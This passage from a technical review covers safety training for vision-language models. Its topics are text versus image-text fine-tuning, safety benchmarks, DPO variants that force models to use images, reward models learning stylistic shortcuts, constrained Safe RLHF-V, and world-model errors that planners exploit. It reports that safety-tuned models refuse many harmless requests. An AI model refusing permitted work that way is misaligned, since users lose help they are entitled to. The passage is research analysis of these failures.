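| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text fine-tuning | 95.75% | 13.99% |
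| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text preference tuning | 90.07% | 13.99% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image-text fine-tuning (VLGuard) | 81.93% | 21.26% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image-text preference tuning, without a reward model | 97.14% | 27.01% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image-text preference tuning, with a reward model | 88.04% | 35.47% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 87.49% | 13.77% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text fine-tuning | 98.93% | 67.42% |
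| Qwen2-VL-7B | Image-text fine-tuning (VLGuard) | 99.82% | 78.39% |

On JailbreakV, text fine-tuning brought LLaVA within 1.4 points of the best image-text method. On VLSBench, it scored 13.99%, while the best image-text method, preference tuning, scored 35.47%. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of adding images, because the two approaches also differed in training method and amount of data. The preference tuning used 30,000 image-text pairs, and the text fine-tuning used only 3,000 examples.

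The two preference-tuning runs without a reward model make a cleaner comparison, because both used the same preference data and the text version only dropped the images. The safety rate on VLSBench was 27.01% with the images and 13.99% without them. Including the images therefore raised this model's safety rate by 13 points, though even the best method left almost two thirds of the answers unsafe.

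### Why text training helped Qwen2-VL so much

Qwen2-VL-7B fits that explanation less well. Text fine-tuning raised its safety rate on VLSBench by 54 points, about five sixths of the gain from image-text fine-tuning. This suggests that text data can teach a model something about dangerous pictures.

One possible explanation is that Qwen2-VL can already recognise what a dangerous picture shows and only needs to learn to react to it. A prompting experiment on a sample of 500 VLSBench pairs gives this some support. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was instructed to analyse the picture and consider the safety of the question before answering, its score rose from 6.6% to 44.5%, higher than any of the training methods achieved on that model. The model evidently had some relevant ability that it wasn't using.

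The rewritten questions might also contain leftover hints. On a sample of 200 questions, Qwen2-VL-7B responded safely to 29.5% without the pictures and 16.0% with them. Without the pictures, it may have refused some questions only because it could not see the "equipment" in question, but the text-only Llama-3.1-8B also responded safely to 20.5%.

The third possibility is that text training made the model more cautious about everything. VLSBench can't rule this out because it has no harmless counterparts to its harmful examples. The safe answers in the training data came from another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Qwen2-VL could have learned to add warnings from them. Most of Qwen2-VL's safe responses after training, 55.70 of the 67.42 points, were warnings rather than refusals.

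MSSBench pairs each question with two scenes, one where the activity is safe and one where it is dangerous. A model should help in the first and warn in the second. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) used Hu and colleagues' setup to repeat the text fine-tuning on Qwen2-VL-7B. The model's accuracy fell from 4.98% to 3.83% on unsafe scenes and rose from 99.23% to 99.61% on safe ones. The training made the model neither more cautious nor safer on these everyday questions.

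These results suggest that text training can teach a capable model to react to drugs, weapons and violence in a picture, but it doesn't seem to teach the model to recognize when the place shown makes an ordinary activity dangerous. This inference is based on two separately trained copies of Qwen2-VL. A direct test would run the same copy on both benchmarks.

### Where the hazard gets lost

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), a study of models' internal states, offers a reason for this limit. The researchers made 60 pairs of photographs that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that turns red or a detergent pod that appears on a child's saucer. They asked three models whether the combination of picture and request was safe, and separately whether the changed detail was there. The models judged an unsafe picture safe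 78 times, and in 61 of those cases they had correctly identified the detail.

They also made pairs in which the picture stays the same and one word of the request changes, for example "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" For each kind of pair, they found the direction in the model's activations that separated safe verdicts from unsafe ones. The direction found from the word-change pairs also altered verdicts on the picture-change pairs, and vice versa. The last step of the judgement is therefore shared between text and images, so text training could improve it.

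When a model detected a hazard but did not identify its significance, the information had not passed from the image tokens to the text that follows them. Text-only training does not train this transfer because it has no image tokens. Strengthening the attention between the image and text tokens during inference recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, compared with 18 for the best of four other methods.

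### What each kind of training costs

Safety gains mean little if the model stops being useful. After Hu and colleagues applied textual unlearning to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model's score on the MM-Vet image test fell from 29.82 to zero. It also scored zero on both parts of the MME test, and its answers became repetitive.

This contradicts Chakraborty and colleagues, who measured no drop on image questions (68.2% before, 68.5% after). The difference may be partly because Chakraborty and colleagues used LoRA, while Hu and colleagues updated all the weights. The training loss is also risky. As the probability p of a harmful answer approaches zero, −log p grows without limit, so training can keep lowering the total loss by making that answer less likely, even if this wrecks the model's language. Hu and colleagues tried another unlearning method whose loss levels off, and LLaVA kept most of its ability,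 scoring 26.74 on MM-Vet, but it reached only 11.72% on VLSBench.

Other text-derived methods can also be too disruptive. *SGM* (2025) tested an adjustment, fitted on text alone, to a model's neurons. The adjusted model gave answers shorter than 50 tokens to 161 of 313 image-text inputs, compared with three when the adjustment was fitted on image-text data. Ordinary fine-tuning on text is much less disruptive. LLaVA's score on MMStar, a visual reasoning test, only fell from 33.74 to 33.68.

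Fine-tuning on image-text safety data can make models refuse harmless requests. VLGuard, the usual dataset, combines about 2,000 unsafe image-text examples with 1,000 ordinary ones, and most of its safe answers are short apologies. After Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on it, the model refused 42.2% of harmless requests when they came with a blank white image and 17.6% when they came without an image. For InternVL2.5-8B the figures were 48.7% and 38.0%, so that model had become overcautious about text-only requests too.

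Ding and colleagues conclude that the training did not teach the models to recognise harmful intent, which seems slightly too harsh. On MSSBench, the VLGuard-trained Qwen2-VL responded cautiously to 62% of unsafe scenes and about 36% of safe ones, so it distinguished them to some degree, but it also refused many requests needlessly.

When Ding and colleagues had a larger model rewrite the apologies in VLGuard's training data as short explanations of why the input was unsafe, accuracy on safe scenes recovered to 91.2%, but accuracy on unsafe scenes fell to 23.0%. A model can also learn to refuse based on superficial features of the input. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found strong accidental links between such features and safe answers in this kind of training data, and showed that a small change of wording could undo much of the apparent safety.

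### Current models and current tests

Scores on VLSBench have improved unevenly. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, 34.1% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were unsafe, compared with 69.4% of Gemma-3-12B's. Two years earlier, the figure for Qwen2-VL-7B was 86%, though the judging may have differed. Model size doesn't seem to explain the differences. On the joint-harm benchmark SIUO, Qwen3-VL-32B gave unsafe answers to 54.5% of the questions, more than Qwen3-VL-8B did. In Hu and colleagues' original VLSBench tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a safety rate of 94.7%, mostly by giving warnings, while GPT-4o reached 21.4%. Hu and colleagues suspect that a separate safety step before the model explains Claude's result.

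Newer tests still find plenty of failures:

- *Reading Scene States* (2026) paired images of situations with leading questions and got harmful help from eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in 45.6% to 72.3% of cases. The questions were designed to draw out such help, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.
- *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) extends joint harm to several harmless images that become unsafe in combination. GPT-5.4 caught 58.5% of the unsafe combinations, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 64.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.4%, each with false alarms on about one safe combination in ten.
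- Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, a benchmark from Apple, also separate borderline cases from clearly unsafe ones. Promptfoo's *VLSU Plugin*, a tool that runs the benchmark, reports that models often exceed 90% accuracy on images or text separately and drop to between 20% and 55% when they must combine them.

Claude Opus 5.5 did better, correctly labelling 88.4% of the cases in the chat part of MSSBench. But Barrios and Barrios (2026), who ran that test in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, also found that the unsafe photographs tended to be larger files. A rule that called every picture with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe scored 82.3%, matching or beating six of the seven commercial models they tested. They released a corrected set on which the rule drops to chance. Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on that set, so its result doesn't depend on image size, but the VLGuard-trained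 models' modest ability to tell safe scenes from unsafe ones might.

The text of a benchmark can still reveal which cases are unsafe. Barrios and Barrios removed the images and measured how often a model still gave a random unsafe case a higher risk score than a random safe one, where guessing gives 50%. The best of 14 open models reached 91% on HoliSafe. Many HoliSafe requests are openly harmful by design, so this is not a mistake in the benchmark, but a model can score well overall without using the image.

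The same problem complicates some of the best recent evidence for text-only data. *SEA-Guard* (2026) presents a guard model (a classifier that labels content as safe or unsafe) trained on text about Southeast Asian norms and daily life. Without any image safety data, it beat comparable models in six of seven image-text settings and did particularly well on MSSBench's household tasks. But Barrios and Barrios found that models could rank cases on those tasks about as well from the instruction alone as with the image. When the safe and unsafe scenes came with identical instructions, every model performed near chance. SEA-Guard may have done well because it reads instructions better, which is still useful in a guard model.

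Safety training seems to transfer more easily from image-text data to text than from text to images. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) trained a guard on image-text data with no text-only examples, and it averaged 83.7% on four text safety tests, 1.2 points above the strongest dedicated text guard. The difference is not very surprising, since only image-text data includes both kinds of input.

A correct label also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In one of Barrios and Barrios's examples, a user standing on a railway track asks for the best camera settings to photograph moving trains. LFM2.5-VL-3B labelled the scene unsafe when asked for a label, but when given only the user's question, it recommended a fast shutter speed and didn't mention the track.

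### Training on the combination

If the missing skill is relating the picture to the request, training data should exercise it. Ding and colleagues built 4,000 training examples, each with two images, and had a larger model write answers that describe the pictures, reason about what the request would mean in that context, and then respond safely. One of their cases pairs a camera with a bedroom, which together can imply secret filming.

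The resulting training method, MIRage, raised InternVL2.5-8B's safety rate on SIUO from 24.9% to 71.3%, while text fine-tuning lowered it to 20.6%. On MSSBench, MIRage raised accuracy from 3.0% to 40.0% on unsafe scenes but lowered it from 99.7% to 87.7% on safe ones. General ability did not decline. However, the second image may matter less than the reasoning, because training on VLGuard with rewritten answers reached 64.2% on SIUO and 35.4% on the unsafe scenes.

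Explaining the danger in a request can make a model refuse more often if the explanation guesses at the user's motives. In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B existing notes about what each user supposedly intended. The share of answers that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%, because many notes assumed bad motives that neither the image nor the text supported. The researchers wrote new notes that record what is visible, what the user asks, how the two relate and what remains uncertain.

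A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees these notes during training. The student sees only the image and request, and writes an answer of n tokens. Training then minimises

(1/n) Σ_t KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

where q_t is the teacher's probability distribution for the next token at position t and p_t is the student's. The student learns to answer as if it had the notes, and after training it no longer needs the teacher.

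With 1,447 safety examples, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 43.9% to 53.5% on SIUO and HoliSafe combined. It also rose from 29.3% to 37.0% on MOSSBench, which contains harmless requests that look risky. On the same model, VLGuard instead lowered the two scores to 40.8% and 8.0%. When Deng and colleagues shuffled the notes so that each was paired with the wrong image, the first score fell back to 43.6%, so the gain came from notes that matched the picture rather than from extra talk about safety. On MSSBench, the score stayed at 39.0% even with matching notes.

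## Preference tuning when the right answer depends on an image

A model can be trained on images without learning to use them. This can happen in preference tuning because the method compares two pieces of text, and the text alone often shows which one an annotator would prefer.

### The loss, with and without an image

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two copies of a model. The reference copy, π_ref, stays frozen while training updates the other, π_θ. For a prompt x and a reply y, the method treats this quantity as the reply's reward:

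r(x, y) = β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The logarithm, called the log-ratio, is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if it has made the reply less likely. The constant β sets how strongly the method holds the model near the reference. The full derivation includes another term that depends only on the prompt, but it cancels in the difference between two rewards. With y_w as the preferred reply and y_l as the rejected one, the loss is

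L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This has the same form as the loss for a reward model, with log-ratios in place of a separate model's scores. The image-conditioned version adds the image m to every probability:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w|m,x) / π_ref(y_w|m,x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|m,x) / π_ref(y_l|m,x)])

All four probabilities use the same image, so the loss never compares what the model does with one image to what it does with another. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, show why this is a problem by splitting the trained model's preference into two parts:

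log π_θ(y_w|m,x) − log π_θ(y_l|m,x) = Δ_text + Δ_image

Here Δ_text is the preference the model would have without the image, and Δ_image is what the image adds. The loss falls as their sum grows, so raising either one lowers it. Suppose the preferred description of a kitchen lists a cup and a plate, and the rejected one adds a vase that isn't there. The model could lower the loss by learning to check the image for the vase, but it could also do so without using the image, by learning to prefer shorter lists.

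Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +4 for the preferred reply and −6 for the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1.0, and the loss is −log σ(1.0) = 0.313, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero. If the preferred reply's log-ratio is still +4 when an uninformative crop replaces the picture, training has made that reply about 55 times more likely whether or not the model can see what the reply describes.

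Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, added a term that keeps the reply fixed and changes the picture, with m′ as a degraded version of the image:

L_image = −log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w|m,x) / π_ref(y_w|m,x)] − β log [π_θ(y_w|m′,x) / π_ref(y_w|m′,x)])

In the example, the image-contrast margin is 0.1 × (4 − 4) = 0 and its loss is 0.693. The standard loss is already low, so only the added term pushes the model to use the picture. The model may still use the picture somewhat when the margin is zero, because the reference model may already assign the reply a higher probability with the full picture, and equal log-ratios preserve that difference. A zero margin shows only that tuning hasn't increased the difference.

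MDPO also has a third term, because the standard loss depends only on the gap between the two replies. As *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) explains, shifting both likelihoods equally leaves the loss unchanged. Log-ratios of −6 and −16 would also give 0.313, even though the good reply is now about 400 times less likely than before. Wang and colleagues often saw the preferred reply become less likely during training, so they added an anchor:

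L_anchor = −log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w|m,x) / π_ref(y_w|m,x)] − δ)

With δ at its default of zero, the anchor loss is 0.513 for a log-ratio of +4 and 1.037 for −6. MDPO minimises the sum of all three terms.

### Tuning with the images removed

Wang and colleagues tuned Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the tuning with every image removed. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 96 questions about pictures, the version tuned without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better. They call this problem unconditional preference, meaning that the model learns which replies people prefer but not how that preference depends on the picture.

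| Model and tuning | Hallucination rate, MMHalBench | Replies naming absent objects, Object HalBench | Objects in the picture that the model mentions, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, untuned | 0.58 | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, standard loss | 0.56 | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B, MDPO | 0.42 | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untuned | 0.57 | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, standard loss | 0.65 | 49.0% | 55.1% |
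| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MDPO | 0.54 | 35.7% | 52.4% |

The test has 96 questions, so a fall from 0.58 to 0.56 is about two answers. Tuning with images therefore hardly helped Bunny on this test, which makes the image-removal result less striking. For LLaVA, the standard loss led to about eight more hallucinated answers, although it lowered hallucination on Object HalBench.

The ablations are better evidence that the image term matters. Bunny's hallucination rate on MMHalBench was 0.42 with the full method, 0.53 without the image term, and 0.48 without the anchor. The full method helped most on questions with a false premise about the picture, where it raised the average score from 1.50 with the standard loss to 4.17 out of six. Training with the standard loss on more preference pairs didn't improve results as much.

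Part of the reduction in hallucination may come from mentioning fewer objects. Bunny mentioned 75.6% of the objects in AMBER's pictures before tuning and 67.4% after MDPO. Wang and colleagues call this loss of object coverage minor, but it could matter to a blind user who relies on the description. Mentioning fewer objects can't explain the whole reduction, since LLaVA hallucinated less after MDPO and still covered slightly more objects than the untuned model.

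The choice of degraded image also matters. A random crop of less than 20% of the picture worked best for Bunny. Unrelated images gave a worse MMHalBench rate of 0.46, probably because they were too easy to tell from the original. In some fields, a suitable m′ is hard to obtain. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* concerns microscope slides with billions of pixels. Researchers can't edit these slides faithfully, and a similar slide from another patient may have the same correct answer.

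### Whether the problem persists

The image-contrast term became widely used, and *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) already presents it as the usual way to extend DPO to images. Work from 2026 still finds that standard preference tuning makes poor use of images and other context, though the size of the problem seems to depend a lot on the preference data.

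Feng and colleagues compared the internal representations of 200 pictures with those of copies that had important parts masked out. The two groups largely overlapped in LLaVA before and after standard DPO. This suggests that tuning hadn't made the model much more sensitive to the missing parts, though overlap between the groups doesn't prove that the model confuses each picture with its own masked copy.

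Their own method makes 30 copies of a picture, masks a random 9% of each, and keeps the copy that CLIP, a model that compares images and text, rates as least similar to the original. It then combines an image-contrast term with a modified comparison of replies. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHalBench fell from 0.54 to 0.36, and its object coverage fell from 51.0% to 46.7%. Without the image term, the rate was 0.38, the same as for RLAIF-V, the earlier project that supplied the preference data. The image term produced most of the gain in MDPO but little of it here, which suggests that good preference pairs can provide much of the same benefit.

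Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measured how much a model's preference for the better reply grows when it receives a helpful caption along with the picture. After training with DPO or either of two variants, adding the caption usually changed the preference by close to zero, which they call context blindness. This isn't direct evidence that the model ignores images, because the picture is present with or without the caption, and a model that reads it well might not need the caption.

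Their results show how much the effect of the standard loss varies. It cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies that named absent objects from 52.7% to 27.4% on Object HalBench, a far larger fall than in the MDPO experiments. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the same measure fell from 16.1% to 6.0%, but the hallucination rate on AMBER rose from 35.5% to 39.9%. Ko and colleagues then added a term that rewards a larger margin when the caption is present. With ordinary DPO on the same captioned data, Qwen2-VL-2B's rate was 2.5% on Object HalBench and 17.5% on AMBER, and the added term lowered these to 1.6% and 16.1%.

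Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, tried two ways of selecting preference pairs from replies sampled from Qwen3-VL-30B, a much stronger model than LLaVA-1.5. Selecting pairs by the final outcome lowered the model's average score on three tests of diagrams, charts and multi-step questions from 81.14 to 75.82. Selecting them with a checklist written for each image and question raised the average from 81.14 to 82.69.

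Each checklist item states something a good reply should get right and gives a reference answer based on the image. A judge model scores the reply 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item, and the preferred reply must score well on the essential ones. The checklists probably help because outcome-based selection would count a reply as good even if it misread a chart and still reached the right answer. But they also reward completeness and sound reasoning, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from better use of the image.

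A more direct test of which input a model trusts comes from Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*. They gave models two passages that supported different answers, both of which contradicted what the model already believed. One passage was ordinary text and the other was an image of text. Let I be the share of questions on which the model consistently gave the image's answer, and T the share on which it consistently gave the text's answer. Their measure of the imbalance is

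G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T)

A positive G means the image dominates, and a negative G means the text does. On this test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B strongly favoured whichever came last. Lee and colleagues then tuned it with DPO on pairs that ranked the true answer above one supported by a misleading image. With the image last, tuning reduced image dominance only slightly, with G falling from 68.47 to 65.57. With the text last, tuning strengthened text dominance. G went from −68.89 to −88.08, and the image's share of the followed answers dropped from about 16% to 6%.

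This result is less surprising given that the image was misleading in every training pair, so the model could lower its loss by relying less on images. Supervised fine-tuning gave a better balance, moving G from 73.82 to 52.04 with the image last and from −68.97 to −67.07 with the text last. However, it also used an extra dataset of mismatched images and descriptions. Because the images contained only text, the experiment tests which source a model relies on, not whether it can recognize what is in a photograph.

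### Reward models that learn style

A separate reward model can have the same problem, because it can also learn what winning replies tend to look like. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested for this by removing the images during training or testing. Text-only shortcuts gave high accuracy on data similar to the training set but worked poorly on unfamiliar data.

In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace some of these shortcuts to how developers collect preference pairs. In MM-RLHF, a commonly used dataset, several models answer each prompt and people rank the answers. The preferred answers often come from the stronger models, whose wording and layout are distinctive, so a reward model can learn to recognise that style instead of checking the answer against the image. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues generally sample all the candidate answers to a prompt from one randomly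 chosen model, so that good and bad answers share a similar style. GPT-5.2 then scores the answers using a reference answer, first side by side and then one at a time. They keep a pair only if both rounds agree on which answer is better.

They also trained reward models on equal amounts of data from different sources. The model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs scored 94.7% on that project's own benchmark but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50%. The model trained on 50,000 of the new pairs scored 77.1% and 75.9% on the same two benchmarks. The MM-RLHF model's results are consistent with a style shortcut, which would produce high accuracy on familiar data and near-chance accuracy elsewhere. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and label reliability, so style may not explain the whole gap.

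Ordinary preference benchmarks can miss a loss of visual ability. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) trains reward models to score generated pictures, using conventional preference pairs plus specially constructed ones. A model trained on the conventional pairs alone matched the full method's 66.3% accuracy on a preference test, but it averaged 78.4% on tests of visual understanding, compared with 85.3% for the full method. The visual tests are built in much the same way as the added pairs, so they may somewhat overstate the full method's advantage.

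### Judging skill learned from text

The *MSRL* experiments showed that text preferences can still help a reward model judge replies to images. Wang and colleagues, a different group from MDPO's, used a reward model that wrote out its reasoning and then named the better of two replies. During reinforcement learning, it received one point for following the required format and another for agreeing with the preference label. The image encoder and projector stayed frozen in the text stage, so only the language backbone could learn from the text preferences.

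Between the caption stage and the final multimodal stage, the caption-trained model judged each example several times. The researchers discarded explanations that disagreed with the majority verdict and kept the most confident of the rest. They then trained the model to reproduce the caption and the explanation when given the actual image.

| Training of the 8B reward model | General questions | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
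|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal preferences only | 57.2% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 66.6% |
| MSRL without the text stage | 62.7% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| MSRL without the final multimodal stage | 70.8% | 74.6% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Full MSRL | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 75.9% |

Without the final stage, the model still beat the one trained only on multimodal preferences by six points on VL-RewardBench. This suggests that it had much of its judging skill before that stage. The skill didn't transfer from text alone, because the model was shown images while it learned to reproduce the explanations.

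Adding the text stage raised accuracy by 12.7 points on general questions and by 4.8 on hallucination. That fits the *BaseReward* results, where the text-trained reward model was weak on hallucination. But the gain on reasoning was even smaller, at 4.0 points, so the small gain wasn't specific to hallucination. The text stage also included 40,000 examples with written explanations, which may account for some of the improvement.

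On another benchmark, MSRL raised accuracy from 84.3% to 96.4% on safety comparisons, but only from 87.3% to 88.6% on visual questions. Safety judgements probably benefit more from text because a reward model can often recognise a safe reply from its wording. MSRL also raised accuracy in judging replies about videos from 80.6% to 85.5%, but a reward model for predicted video has to assess the footage itself.

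Comparisons with other published reward models need more care. *MSRL* lists R1-Reward, an earlier model, at 71.4% on VL-RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues found that R1-Reward's original evaluation always put the preferred reply first, and they measured 50.8% when they repeated it. This doesn't affect the table above, because the *MSRL* researchers trained all of those versions themselves.

Another way to use a judge's text skills is to give it a written checklist. Checklists from Yu and colleagues raised an untrained Qwen3-VL-30B judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 65.5% to 73.5%, while asking it to reason step by step without a checklist lowered its accuracy to 60.2%. The checklist puts many of the relevant image facts into words, so the judge has to work out less from the image itself, but the other models that write the checklist still have to get those facts right.

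### Separating helpfulness from safety

A single preference label can also hide a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. If a user sends a photograph of some pills and asks how many to take, a flat refusal may be safe but useless, while a detailed answer could be helpful but dangerous. An annotator who can only choose the "better" reply has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and the label doesn't record that decision.

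*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from text-only models in which annotators label each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and safety. Its dataset, BeaverTails-V, covers 20 categories of harm. Images matter more in BeaverTails-V than in SPA-VL, an older safety dataset. Adding the image raised Qwen2-VL-7B's share of unsafe answers from 3.6% to 27.6% on BeaverTails-V, but only from 4.0% to 10.8% on SPA-VL. Annotators tended to focus on different parts of an image and disagree about safety, so the researchers graded harm as minor, moderate or severe to make the labels more consistent.

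They then train two models. The reward model R scores helpfulness and the cost model C scores harm. The cost model learns from pairs, but its loss has an extra term that makes unsafe replies score above zero and safe ones below. A ranking alone couldn't provide this threshold, because the safer of two replies may still be unsafe. With x now standing for the image and text together, the aim is to

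maximise the average of R(y, x), subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0

The algorithm turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [−J_R(θ) + λ J_C(θ)]

J_R and J_C are the average reward and cost of the model's replies. After each step, the algorithm adds α(J_C − b) to the weight λ, where α is a step size and b is the allowed cost, and keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum. The weight therefore rises while the replies are more harmful than allowed and falls when they are less harmful.

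Suppose a frank answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while an answer with a proper warning has a reward of 2 and a cost of −0.5. Their combined scores are 3 − λ and 2 + 0.5λ. The frank answer scores higher when λ is zero, but the answer with the warning overtakes it once λ exceeds two thirds.

Ji and colleagues found this training much less stable with images than with text alone. The model could collapse without a fixed upper limit on λ, so they added one, which they call a budget bound. In their runs, λ quickly reached the limit, stayed there while the model became safer, then oscillated and fell to zero. Fixing λ in advance worked poorly because the results depended heavily on the chosen value, and in some runs the model ended up producing gibberish.

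The constraint applies to every reply, but the algorithm's penalty uses the average cost, so many very safe replies could offset a few dangerous ones.

GPT-4o judged each tuned model's replies against the original model's. A win rate of 0.5 means no overall change.

| Model | Safety, BeaverTails-V | Helpfulness, BeaverTails-V | Safety, VLSBench | Helpfulness, VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.579 | 0.770 | 0.611 | 0.814 |
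| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.580 | 0.630 | 0.534 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.689 | 0.720 | 0.605 | 0.850 |

The combined method improved both helpfulness and safety for all three models, as intended. DPO on the helpfulness labels alone lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's safety win rate on BeaverTails-V to 0.235. Reinforcement learning on the safety labels alone raised it to 0.957, so a developer who cared only about safety would do better with that than with the combined method.

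Ji and colleagues summarise the gains as 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. These figures appear to be relative to the starting win rate of 0.5, which would mean a win rate of about 67%, not a drop of 34 percentage points in harmful answers. A win means only that the new reply was safer than the old one. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely to only 6.6% of VLSBench, so a model could beat it often and still be unsafe most of the time.

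Harm was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model picked the more helpful reply 82.2% of the time, but the cost model picked the safer one only 54.5% of the time, little better than chance. With 30,000 pairs, the cost model reached 80.4% and correctly classified 89.7% of replies as safe or unsafe. The remaining errors matter because training can only reduce the harm that the cost model detects.

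## How world-model errors become unsafe actions, and whether planning constraints prevent it

A judge model can assess a chatbot's reply by reading it, but a world model's prediction can look harmless and still lead to harm if it is wrong and a planner acts on it. For example, a robot's world model might predict an empty corridor when something is in the way. An annotator who saw only the predicted picture would have no reason to object, because an empty corridor breaks no content policy.

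### One collision, from camera to training data

In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot approaching an obstacle it can't see. In a version with some invented details, a hospital robot carries medicine down a corridor at 1 metre per second. Its camera showed a drip stand a few seconds ago, but a laundry cart now blocks the view. The robot's latent state hasn't kept a record of the stand, so the robot can't allow for it.

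The world model therefore predicts a 1% chance of collision if the robot drives straight on, when the true chance is 40%. The planner adds the travel time in seconds to 100 times the predicted chance of collision:

- Straight on: 6 + 100 × 0.01 = 7
- Detour: 9 + 100 × 0 = 9

The robot drives straight on. With the correct prediction, that plan would have cost 46 and the detour would have won.

Any prediction above 3% would have been enough to send the robot round. A prediction of 5% would still be badly wrong but harmless. A slip from 3.5% to 2.5% would barely affect the model's measured accuracy, but it would change the plan. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant relation between plans, such as which plan ranks safest. An average prediction score can't show whether an error is decision-critical, because that also depends on the planner and the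 available plans. They cite earlier work which found that one-step prediction accuracy need not correlate with control performance.

As the robot passes the cart, the stand comes into view 0.6 metres ahead. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes 0.5 metres, so the robot would avoid the stand if it braked immediately. But if the control system needs 0.3 seconds to react, the robot travels 0.3 metres before it starts braking and hits the stand.

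The error can also get into the training data. Suppose that on a later trip a safety monitor overrides the planner and brakes in time. If the log pairs the planner's proposed action ("continue") with the outcome of the monitor's braking (a stop without contact), the next version of the model may learn that driving past laundry carts is safe. The log would be correct for training a model of the robot and its monitor together, but not for training a model to predict what happens if the robot keeps driving.

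The same collision could also have happened if the model had predicted it correctly but the planner's cost function had no term for hitting a drip stand. In that case, a better world model wouldn't help. To tell such causes apart, developers need records of the latent states, the rejected plans and the executed actions. According to Wang and colleagues, studies of real systems often lack these records.

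### What the latent state leaves out

The drip stand is an example of a detail that safety needs but the task may not. With h as the history, e(h) as the latent state and a as the actions under consideration, the state is sufficient for predicting the reward r if

p(r | h, a) = p(r | e(h), a)

and sufficient for predicting the safety cost c if

p(c | h, a) = p(c | e(h), a)

If the robot can knock over the drip stand and still arrive on time, histories with and without the stand lead to the same reward and differ only in safety cost. Training on reward alone therefore doesn't push the encoder to represent them differently. If the encoder merges them into one state, even a perfect model of how that state changes can't recover whether the stand was there.

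Keeping more information doesn't fully solve the problem. Studies in the survey found that visual models can use capacity on predictable but irrelevant backgrounds, and that these distractions disrupt agents that rely on the models. Those studies measured task performance, so they don't show how often a model drops a hazard from its latent state. A model can also retain outdated information, for example if a nurse moves the stand and the latent state keeps it in its old place.

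### Errors that grow during a rollout

A mistake in one step of a rollout carries over into every later one. This is compounding error. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in a single step, and let L be the most by which one step can multiply an existing difference between two states. After k steps, the error is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

With a one-step error ε of 1 centimetre, the error after 20 steps is at most 20 centimetres if L is 1, but could reach 187 centimetres if L is 1.2. If L is 0.8, it never exceeds 5 centimetres, because the system shrinks earlier errors at each step. These are worst cases for a fixed ε. In practice, the one-step error may grow, since a rollout that has gone wrong can reach states unlike anything in the training data.

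Many planners limit the problem by executing only the first action of each plan, observing the result and planning again. The new observation corrects the starting point for the next plan, provided the camera can see what matters. Shorter rollouts also reduce the error but miss later hazards. The hospital robot needs 0.8 metres to stop, so a planner that looks half a second ahead would predict the collision only when it was too late to stop.

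### Why search finds the model's mistakes

A planner searches for the plan with the best predicted score. A plan can score well because it is good or because the world model is wrong about it, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases. Model exploitation occurs when the planner chooses an action because the model's error makes it look better than it is, which can happen without an attacker.

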